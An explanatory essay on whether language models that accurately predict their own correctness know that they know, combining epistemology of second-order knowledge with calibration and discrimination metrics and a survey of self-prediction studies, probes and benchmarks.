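# Whether a language model that accurately predicts its own correctness knows that it knows

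## What it would take for a model to know that it knows

Large language models answer many factual questions correctly and get others wrong, and the wrong answers often sound as confident as the right ones. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate, before answering, how likely they are to get a question right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study, found that models can learn to do this well, at least on questions of the kind they trained on. As the title suggests, it is natural to say that a model that can tell which questions it will get right knows what it knows. Whether that description is correct is partly an experimental question and partly a philosophical one about what knowledge is.

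A model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" Before answering, it estimates a 90% chance that it can answer correctly. It then answers "Canberra". The answer and the forecast are both right, but it is much harder to say what the model knows about itself. Something inside it may have registered that it had the answer. The estimate may instead reflect only that questions about capital cities are easy, in which case it would have suited almost any model. Or the model may give 90% for every question. An estimate like this is called a self-prediction here, and knowing that one knows something is called second-order knowledge. The issue is whether an accurate self-prediction is ever second-order knowledge.

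### Knowledge and second-order knowledge

Knowledge requires more than being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of William, who flips a coin and confidently believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. When it does, William was right, but he didn't know. The traditional analysis excludes such cases by requiring justification. It holds that someone knows that p if and only if p is true, they believe that p, and they have adequate justification for believing it. Almost all epistemologists now think that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge, though most still regard each condition as necessary.

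The belief condition requires outright belief, which is something like having settled the question. A spectator who thinks the home team will probably win does not, in this sense, believe that it will. The justification condition does not require people to be able to state their justification. Most people could not say what justifies their belief that five plus five is ten, but they still know it.

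Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p" and KKp for "the agent knows that it knows that p". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe cannot see the yard but can hear a hen clucking in it. She knows that there is a hen there (Kp), and she can also know that she knows it (KKp). She cannot tell whether there is a dog in the yard, because the dog never barks, and she can know that she does not know this (K¬Kq, where q is "there is a dog in the yard"). The clucking is evidence about the yard, but KKp is a claim about Zoe, so evidence for it has to bear on her, for example that she can hear and that nothing else nearby clucks.

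A person may know something without knowing that they know it. The philosopher Colin Radford described a man, Albert, who is asked in a quiz when Queen Elizabeth died. Albert thinks he is guessing, but he answers "1603" and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford held that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it and never forgot it, even though he doesn't think he knows it. Other philosophers dispute this, but if Radford is right, Albert has Kp without KKp. Some models look rather like Albert. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict their own correctness on trivia and then tested them on other kinds of task, the models mostly underestimated how likely they were to be right.

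A model that predicts its own correctness from the question alone has not yet produced a particular answer p. It estimates whether there is some answer that it knows, much as a person can be sure they know an actor's name even when they can't recall it. Knowing that there is such an answer is written K∃x K(x is the answer), which is a weaker claim than KKp for a specific p. Below, KKp covers both, except where the difference matters.

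Whether a model's self-prediction counts as knowing that it knows is a separate question from whether the KK principle is true. The principle holds that whoever knows something also knows that they know it (Kp → KKp). Jaakko Hintikka defended it in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his case as relying on a very strong concept of knowledge, on which one knows only if no further inquiry could give one reason to stop believing. Evidence that strong must also rule out the possibility that one does not know, since discovering that would be a reason to stop. Hintikka accepted that the everyday concept may be different, and on that concept animals and small children seem to know things without having any idea of knowledge. In 2000, Timothy Williamson argued against the principle using cases of inexact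 knowledge, such as someone judging the height of a distant tree by eye. Because their eyesight is imprecise, they can know that the tree is not n inches tall only if it is not n+1 inches tall either. They know that the tree is not one inch tall, so by the KK principle they know that they know it, and can infer, and come to know, that it is not two inches tall. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that they "know" the tree is not its actual height. One of the assumptions must therefore be false, and Williamson rejected the KK principle. The principle applies to every knower and everything they know. If it is false, some knowers lack second-order knowledge, but a particular model may or may not be among them. If it is true, any model that knows p also knows that it knows, regardless of its self-predictions.

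### How a model produces an answer and an estimate

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) divides the process of producing each token into four stages. The model turns the input into numbers that encode each token and its position. A stack of layers then reworks these numbers, with each layer combining information from different parts of the text. The model uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

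Token probabilities, the most obvious place to look for a model's confidence, measure how likely the model is to produce a particular wording. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about the first president, but the probability of that answer is split between them. So a low probability for one phrasing doesn't necessarily mean the model has low confidence in the fact.

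A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were correct. If 20 were, the model's success rate on that question was two thirds, and a perfect self-prediction would also be two thirds. A success rate only measures how often the outputs were correct, so a further argument is needed to show that the model has knowledge.

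A model's internal states, or hidden states, are the numbers that pass between its layers. Chatbot users see only text, but researchers who have the model itself can read these states and turn them into an estimate of the model's correctness in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a chosen set of examples, here questions labelled by whether the model had answered them correctly. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to read some property from the internal states without changing the model.

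Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model so that this output gave the probability that "I know" the answer, which they call P(IK). They also tried having the model state its confidence as a percentage in ordinary text, but early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the extra output. The "90%" in a case like the Canberra one may therefore be something the model wrote or a number that researchers read from an added output.

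### Whether models know anything to begin with

Only what is true can be known, so knowing that you know something (KKp) implies knowing it (Kp). A model that does not know that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot know that it knows this. Many people deny that models know such things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, describes two positions. Yildirim and Paul grant models "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not the grounded, conceptual understanding that humans have. Goddu and colleagues go further and deny that current models have genuine beliefs.

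Others are more willing to attribute knowledge or beliefs to models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) measures models against the main philosophical theories of representation and defends the idea that they have beliefs against several standard challenges, but leaves open whether they have the kind of belief that goes into complex plans of action. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a middle position, crediting models with "a kind of animal knowledge" but denying that they have access to the reasons why that knowledge is well founded. If second-order knowledge requires such access, a model could know many facts without knowing that it knows any of them.

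Some philosophers recognise a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may simply be counting the students who answer "Vienna". If models have beliefs, they know a lot in this sense. But in this sense William knew that the coin would land tails, and any correct self-prediction that a model believed would be second-order knowledge, however it came about. The question is therefore only interesting for a stronger sense of "know". We can grant, for the sake of argument, that models do know some facts in the stronger sense, including what the capital of Australia is.

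### The argument

The conditions on knowledge apply to knowledge of knowledge too. Put "the model knows that p" in the place of p. For the model to know that it knows, it must really know that p, it must believe that it does, and that belief needs adequate support. Spelled out for self-predictions, the case for second-order knowledge goes like this:

1. The model's self-predictions are accurate.
2. They are about the model's own knowledge.
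3. They are the model's own, belief-like states.
4. They rest on a basis good enough for knowledge.

So when the model knows an answer and its self-prediction is high, it knows that it knows.

Kadavath and colleagues write that a model with calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?" (answers whose stated probabilities match how often they come true) "must know something about what it knows". This goes almost directly from premise 1 to the conclusion. The step may be safe, but it assumes the other three premises, and each of them could be false while the first is true.

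Establishing Premise 1 requires testing the model on many questions, including some that it gets wrong. The Canberra case alone is not enough, because a model that puts 90% on every answer would have passed that test.

Premise 2 concerns what the model's prediction is about. An experienced teacher can look over an exam paper and predict quite accurately how many pupils will pass, without thinking about any particular pupil. Her prediction is about the paper. If a model's prediction that it has a 90% chance of being correct is likewise about the question, it can be accurate without being a judgement about what the model knows.

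One objection to premise 3 is that a probe on a model's internal states could tell the researcher something the model doesn't know, just as a thermometer can accurately measure a patient's temperature without the patient knowing the reading. Even if the estimate does belong to the model, 90% is a degree of confidence, and knowledge traditionally requires outright belief. A defender of the argument can reply that the model at least knows that it *probably* knows, which is a weaker conclusion, though the difference may not matter much.

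Premise 4 rules out William's coin. It is worded broadly to cover whatever knowledge requires beyond true belief. Philosophers who agree on the facts will disagree most about this premise. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that generally produces true beliefs, may be satisfied by a good track record. Someone who thinks that a knower needs access to the grounds for their belief will require more than that.

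### The rival reading

The main alternative to this argument keeps premise 1 but explains a self-prediction as a third-person estimate of how difficult the question is. On this view, the model has learned that questions about capital cities are easy and questions about minor sporting records are hard, and it would be just as accurate about another model of similar ability. Kadavath and colleagues note in a footnote that the model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?" rather than whether it knows the answer.

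Evidence that looks like self-knowledge often fits this reading too. In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", a model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no examples of this kind. The article makes the question easy for any competent reader, and an outside observer who saw the same text would have raised its estimate as well, so the rise doesn't show that the model noticed it now had the answer.

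The two readings can be told apart only on questions where models differ, where this model is right and most others would be wrong, or the reverse. Some recent work on such differences supports the rival reading. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models to predict their own correct answers and each other's, and found no advantage for a model predicting itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) put the share of reliable variation in models' accuracy across academic subjects that is specific to the individual model at about 0.04, which means that models mostly do badly on the same subjects. But Blandfort and Pawar point out that when there is so little about an individual model to know, a failure to find self-knowledge is weak evidence about whether the model could have it.

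A third possibility is that a model's estimate of its own correctness is specific to that model but doesn't involve inspecting the knowledge itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that a model registers whether it knows a person or thing through a mechanism separate from those that retrieve facts about it. The estimate could come from such a mechanism.

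A model might know that it knows an answer even if it predicts its own correctness without consulting anything about itself. Most adults could work out that they know the capital of France from the fact that nearly everyone does, and it would be odd to deny that someone who reasoned this way knew that they knew it. Measuring how accurately a model predicts its correctness can't settle whether second-order knowledge requires consulting something about oneself.

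## Being calibrated and telling right answers from wrong ones

The case for second-order knowledge assumes that a model's predictions of its own correctness are accurate, which can mean two things. A model is calibrated if the answers it rates at 80% turn out right about 80% of the time. It discriminates if it gives higher estimates to the questions it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A model can have either property without the other. The literature doesn't always distinguish the terms. For instance, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean discrimination.

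### How to score a set of predictions

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins, say from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its answers that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, so a perfect score is 0. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains why bins are needed. Perfect calibration means that, for every p between 0 and 1, a share p of the answers with a prediction of exactly p are right, and no finite test has enough answers at each exact value to check that.

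The Brier score is the average squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a model that gives 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The score mixes several things together, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for psychologists, separate like this:

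Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

Outcome variance is c(1 − c), where c is the share of answers that are right, so the predictions don't affect it. Calibration error resembles ECE but squares the gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between the success rate in each group of questions with the same prediction and the overall success rate. It is high when the predictions separate questions the model does well on from questions it does badly on.

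The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for predictions that carry no information and 1 for predictions that separate the two groups perfectly. Halving every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on their order.

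### One test and three predictors

Suppose a model answers 50 history and 50 chemistry questions. It gets 45 of the history questions and 25 of the chemistry questions right, for a total of 70 out of 100. Predictor A gives every question a 0.7 chance of being answered correctly. Predictor B gives 0.6 to every question the model gets right and 0.5 to every question it gets wrong. Predictor C gives 0.9 to every history question and 0.5 to every chemistry question.

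| Predictor | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B: 0.6 if right, 0.5 if wrong | 0.43 | 0.187 | 0.21 | 0.187 | 1.0 |
| C: 0.9 for history, 0.5 for chemistry | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in each row, since the answers are the same.

Predictor A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the 30 mistakes, so calibration is not sufficient for knowing which answers one knows. Predictor B shows that it isn't necessary either. B's estimates are much too low for the right answers and much too high for the wrong ones, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use them to sort all 100 answers correctly. A timid pupil might be like this, saying "maybe" when she knows the answer and "I doubt it" when she doesn't.

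B also shows that the scores need careful interpretation. Its ECE is 0.43 only if the bins separate 0.5 from 0.6. If both values are in one bin, the average prediction is 0.57, the success rate is 0.70, and the ECE falls to 0.13. B's calibration error also cancels most of the credit for its perfect resolution, so B has a worse Brier score than C, even though C can't tell right history answers from wrong ones. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports all three scores together because predictions that barely separate right answers from wrong ones can have a low ECE.

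Predictor C is the most difficult of the three for the argument because its calibration is perfect and its AUROC is respectable. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. C scores the right answer higher in 1,125 pairs, lower in 125, and the same in 850. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74. C uses only the subject of each question and the model's accuracy in each of the two subjects. A teacher with the model's past marks could predict exactly as well, and because models mostly do badly on the same subjects, another model's marks might work nearly as well.

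One way to detect a predictor like Predictor C is to measure AUROC within each subject. Predictor C gives the same 0.9 to all 50 history answers, 45 right and 5 wrong, so its AUROC for history is 0.5. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones within a subject must be using more specific information than its accuracy in that subject. That information could still be a feature of the question, such as an obscure name in it.

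### Repairing calibration afterwards

Bad calibration is often easy to fix. Replacing Predictor B's 0.6 with 1 and its 0.5 with 0 lowers both the ECE and the Brier score to 0, while the AUROC stays at 1. Replacing Predictor A's 0.70 can't improve its discrimination, because every answer would still have the same score.

The standard calibration methods usually change a model's scores while keeping their ranking the same or nearly the same. Platt scaling passes the raw scores through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling adjusts only one. Researchers choose these numbers using questions on which the model's answers have already been graded. As long as the curve rises, the ranking doesn't change. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can turn neighbouring scores into ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it can't reverse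 their order.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering, often with confidence close to 0 or 1, and that temperature scaling helped. Recalibration still works on much newer models. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) combined two confidence reports from each model, applied Platt scaling or isotonic regression, and cut the ECE to about a tenth of its value for the raw reports. It classed some of its models as "discriminative but miscalibrated", like Predictor B.

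A method of measuring confidence, like a model, can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared ways of extracting confidence from models that answer questions about medical images. A measure based on the probability of the chosen answer label was among the best at separating right from wrong answers on 11 of 12 models, but on several of them it was among the worst calibrated. Likewise, Kadavath and colleagues' models were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks because they underestimated how often they would be right, but this doesn't by itself show that they had become worse at distinguishing the questions they could answer correctly from those they couldn't.

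After this kind of repair, "90%" means that answers with the same raw score were right nine times out of ten on the researcher's test questions. The repair can be made without changing the model. The calibration now comes from somebody who marked the model's answers, so it would be odd to count it as evidence that the model monitors what it knows.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a correction that can change the ranking. They trained decision trees to estimate correctness from the model's confidence and other features, including the length of the question and answer and the probability the model assigned to the question's wording. The trees can separate right answers from wrong ones better than the original confidence because they use more information. But anyone can measure a question's length without consulting the model, so an improvement that comes from length is no evidence about whether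 the model has access to its own knowledge.

### Separating self-monitoring from skill at the task

AUROC also has a problem, because it depends on how good someone is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs at chance on a two-choice task. That person's right answers are lucky guesses, like William's correct call of the coin, so the person can't tell them from the wrong ones. A better performer will usually have a higher AUROC than a worse one, even if both are equally good at judging themselves.

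Psychologists deal with this using meta-d′, which builds on a standard measure of skill called d′ ("d-prime"). For example, a model might have to decide whether a sentence is missing a "the". Signal detection theory treats each sentence as producing evidence for a missing word. The evidence varies randomly, but its average is higher for sentences that are missing the word. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It can be estimated as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of sentences with a missing word that the model flags, F is the share of intact sentences it flags, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, d′ is about 2.

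An ideal observer would rate their confidence using all of this evidence, and would be most confident when it points most strongly one way. Their d′ determines how well their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, and the confidence ratings leave out 30% of the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can be above 1 if the confidence draws on information that arrived after the answer.

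Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave the missing-"the" task to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models also judged whether sentences were positive or negative and whether they came from speech or writing. Each model did at least 10,000 trials per task. Every M-ratio was above 0.5 and below 1, ranging from moderate to nearly ideal. Models that were better at a task weren't always better at monitoring themselves on it. DeepSeek had the highest d′ at telling speech from writing, but GPT-5's M-ratio on that task was 0.21 higher.

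These ratios are good evidence that the models' confidence uses much of the information behind their answers, but weaker evidence of second-order knowledge. The ideal observer only has to register how strongly a sentence seems to be missing a word, which is a fact about the sentence. The calculation doesn't require a further state that represents the observer's own knowledge.

The M-ratio also doesn't apply to questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", which have no pair of alternatives to tell apart. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that treating "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives makes the ratio close to 1 for any model, because d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. An earlier version of the paper used the M-ratio this way. The current version instead measures the share of the uncertainty about an answer's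 correctness that the model's confidence removes.

On trivia questions, this share ranged from 15% to 30% for four small open models from 2023 and 2024, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, so no model had to report on itself. For this reason, Cacioli says that a high value doesn't imply that a model "knows that it knows" in any deep sense.

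### What the 2026 benchmarks found

A recent example from research mathematics shows poor calibration with useful discrimination. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They then had it try to settle them. After they excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The average forecast was 62%, but the model settled only nine, or about 10%.

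The model's ECE was 0.51, and its Brier score of 0.35 was worse than it would have got by giving 50% every time. Its AUROC was still 0.71. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, and the model chose the problems, leaving out any it would have rated below 50%.

A record of scores by subject can't explain that result, since every problem came from the same branch of mathematics. But Khaitan and colleagues found that forecasts were often high for problems whose structure the model could exploit. A mathematician or another model might have spotted the same structure and ranked the problems in a similar order.

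*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides a much larger dataset for ordinary exam questions. In it, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional subjects, and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROCs ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than chance, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Predictor C's 0.74 would fall within this range, though the AUROC a score sheet could reach on MMLU depends on how much a model's accuracy varies across subjects.

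Cacioli also sorted the questions into six broad domains. The average AUROC within a domain ranged from 0.655 for formal reasoning to 0.750 for applied and professional subjects. Since the models told right answers from wrong ones within each domain, they can't have relied only on their average accuracy in each of the six. They could still have relied on their average accuracy in narrower subjects, because each domain combines several of the 56 subjects.

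AUROC can also rise from one model to the next for different reasons. It rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions the older one had confidently gotten wrong. It was hardly any less confident about the ones it still got wrong. AUROC also rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, and in this case confidence on the remaining mistakes fell from 89 to 81. Cacioli takes this as a sign of better monitoring. But confidence fell by about the same amount, from 86 to 78, on the questions where Opus 4.5 had corrected the mistake. On these questions, at least, the added doubt didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it looks more like a better sense of which questions are hard.

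Another approach is to have models act on their confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items in six areas, from learning invented words to comparing numbers. In five of the areas, the model answered a question, then chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdraw delta, the rate at which a model withdraws wrong answers minus the rate at which it withdraws right ones. A model that treats all its answers alike has a delta of zero.

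Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest at 39. Five models, including four Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although almost all of them were right. Even the selective models varied by task. Sonnet's delta was 8 points on the learning items and 93 on the number comparisons and similar tasks. On six deliberately misleading learning questions, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, and they kept and bet on every one.

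The evidence for some of the labels is weak. A later re-analysis, which Cacioli describes in the atlas, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen reasoning model had made only 24 and 27 errors, too few to establish that they keep their answers regardless. Cacioli describes the accuracy and monitoring rankings as largely inverted, but reports a correlation of only 0.16 between accuracy and the withdraw delta. The independent support for an inversion came from the study of small open models, and it disappeared when Cacioli corrected a marking program that had been rejecting right answers in long sentences.

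In the sixth area, models chose before answering whether to go ahead, ask for a hint at half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet went ahead 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as a sign that it monitors its answers but doesn't use that monitoring to regulate what it does. A simpler explanation is that going ahead was usually the best choice, since Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. A model with excellent knowledge of its own abilities would have done much the same.

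How researchers ask for confidence greatly affects how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Twenty models appear in both the battery and the atlas, and their AUROCs in one don't predict their AUROCs in the other (the rank correlation is 0.00). DeepSeek R1, which withdrew nearly everything in the battery, reached an AUROC of 0.769 on MMLU when it stated its confidence. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) found a similar difference within Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose confidence followed its accuracy fairly well on one set of questions. On another set, which had twelve questions, it gave a confidence of 100 on eleven and 95 on the other, whether or not it was right.

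Even the choice of scale matters. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 75% of models' ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on just three numbers, and a 0–20 scale gave consistently better results. All these reports agree less than one would expect if they came from a single internal record of what a model knows. The disagreement doesn't rule out such a record, though, because one record could still produce different answers when the model gives a percentage, places a bet or decides whether to withdraw.

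## Predicting before answering and judging an answer already given

The model gave some of the confidence reports compared above before answering and others afterwards. Before answering, it has to judge its own ability, as in "Can you name the capital of Australia?" Afterwards, it has to judge a claim about the world, as in "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" Kadavath and colleagues used a different measure for each. P(IK) is the estimated probability that "I know" the answer, given only the question, and P(True) is the estimated probability that a particular answer, already given, is correct.

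### P(IK)

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues turned the 30 answers they had sampled for each trivia question into labels. If 20 answers were right and 10 were wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a prediction p, the training loss on those 30 copies is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's success rate on the question. The prediction comes from the extra output described earlier, called a value head. The head produces a number at every token, but training corrected only the number at the last token of the question, before the model had started its answer.

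A high success rate doesn't always mean knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picked one at random would be right about 75% of the time. A P(IK) of 75% would be accurate here even if the model had no idea what a composite number was.

The scores below are for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. A question counted as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

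| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
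| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

GSM8K was not in the training data in either case. The Brier scores on GSM8K look better than they should because the model got most of the problems wrong, so it could score well by predicting a low probability of being correct on every problem.

After training on trivia alone, the model had a higher AUROC on arithmetic than on trivia but a worse Brier score. It ranked the sums well but assigned them inaccurate probabilities. Training on arithmetic too cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042, and much of that improvement probably came from better calibration, since the ranking was already good. The good ranking is not very surprising, because sums with bigger numbers are harder and the size of the numbers is easy to see.

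The model's predictions were much worse on LAMBADA. Its Brier score was 0.431, well above the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%, because it gave low predictions to nearly every passage. If the head had learned from trivia to read some general record of what the model knows, it should have done better on LAMBADA. Such a record could still exist, since the head may have learned an easier method that only works for trivia.

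### P(True)

P(True) needs no extra output. After the model answers a question, the researchers show it the question and its answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)".

When the prompt contained no worked examples, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples helped, though more with calibration than with telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own answers also helped. In one prompt, the model sees the question of who was the third US president, along with five earlier attempts (Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington), and has to say whether "James Monroe" is correct. The extra attempts clearly improved the model's judgement of short answers but helped less with computer programs and worked maths solutions, perhaps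 because two correct solutions rarely look alike.

P(True) is still in use. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) obtains it from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 by asking about each answer in a second call. In the same experiment, an automatic marker rejected 14 of DeepSeek's answers to 100 trivia questions and 12 of Sonnet's, but a check by hand found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were correct. A P(True) of 95% on one of those seven correct answers would have looked like overconfidence. Kadavath and colleagues also marked trivia by comparing strings, so some of their "I don't know" labels may belong to questions that the model answered correctly in unexpected words.

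### What each estimate is about

Kadavath and colleagues make the same distinction as the Canberra example. P(True) concerns an external fact, even when the model produced the answer, whereas P(IK) is "really a question about the model". They also point out that a language model usually can't tell whether it wrote a given text, so it usually judges P(True) without knowing whose answer it is. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge than larger models' answers, so a model isn't especially good at judging its own.

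The two estimates are related. Write π(a) for the probability that the model gives answer a, and P(True | a) for the probability that a is correct. Then, for estimates that are consistent with each other,

P(IK) = Σ π(a) × P(True | a)

where the sum runs over all the answers the model might give. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" on 80% of runs and "Sydney" on 20%, and puts the chance that each is right at 0.95 and 0.03. Its P(IK) should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.03, or about 0.77. A geographer could improve on the 0.95 and the 0.03, but no amount of geography would supply the 80%. That number is a fact about the model, and P(IK) depends on it while P(True) does not.

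The formula describes what a perfect P(IK) would equal, but a model could estimate P(IK) from the general difficulty of the question without computing the sum.

Neither estimate is by itself second-order knowledge. For a high P(True) to become second-order knowledge, the model must recognise the answer as its own, and being right must amount to knowing. P(IK) is already about the model, so only the second condition remains, and the composite number example shows that it isn't always met.

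In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to state their confidence once before the working and again after the answer. The training compares the first estimate with the model's success rate across all attempts at the question, and the second with whether that particular attempt succeeded. If a model gets a question right two thirds of the time, the ideal first estimate is always 2/3, while the ideal second estimate is 1 when the attempt is correct and 0 when it is wrong.

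Finlay and colleagues then swapped the two targets. On TriviaQA, which was not part of the training, the swap raised the ECE of their 30-billion-parameter model's later estimate from 0.111 to 0.256 but lowered its AUROC only from 0.857 to 0.840. The harm was therefore mostly to calibration. In a smaller model tested on the kind of maths it had trained on, the swap did not harm calibration either.

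These scores cover only the later estimate. For comparison, Finlay and colleagues trained a version of the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before thinking. Its ECE on maths was excellent, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508. Like Predictor A, it seems to have given nearly every question the same confidence score.

### Reading a prediction before the first word

A probe can look for a prediction that the model never states. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the internal states of six open models at the end of each question, before they had produced any of the answer. They averaged the states for questions that a model went on to get right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀). The difference between the averages, w = μ₁ − μ₀, is a direction in the space of internal states. A new question with state h gets the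 score

(h − μ) · w / |w|

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score measures how far the state lies towards the "right answer" side. About 160 questions were enough for the probe to work reasonably well.

They trained the probe on trivia and compared it with an outside observer, a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text. On new trivia questions, the outside observer did better for five of the six models, by about 0.05 in AUROC. The probe did better for all six models on two other sets of factual questions, which asked what country a city is in and when notable people were born. In predicting whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer correctly, the probe's AUROC was 0.880 on cities and 0.708 on birth years, compared with 0.672 and 0.583 for the outside observer.

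So the internal states contained useful information that the outside observer had not learned from trivia. That information might be specific to the model's knowledge, or it might be a richer description of the question, since a 70-billion-parameter model probably represents a question in more detail than a text summary does.

Some models answered "I don't know" although the prompt was designed to elicit an answer. The probe gave those questions lower scores than the ones the models attempted and got wrong, even though both were labeled as wrong in its training. The signal the probe detects is therefore correlated with whether the model declines to answer, but this doesn't establish that the signal causes the model to decline.

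The trivia probe failed on maths word problems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.499 to 0.601. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on maths and programming. These probes did better, but longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present but harder to extract.

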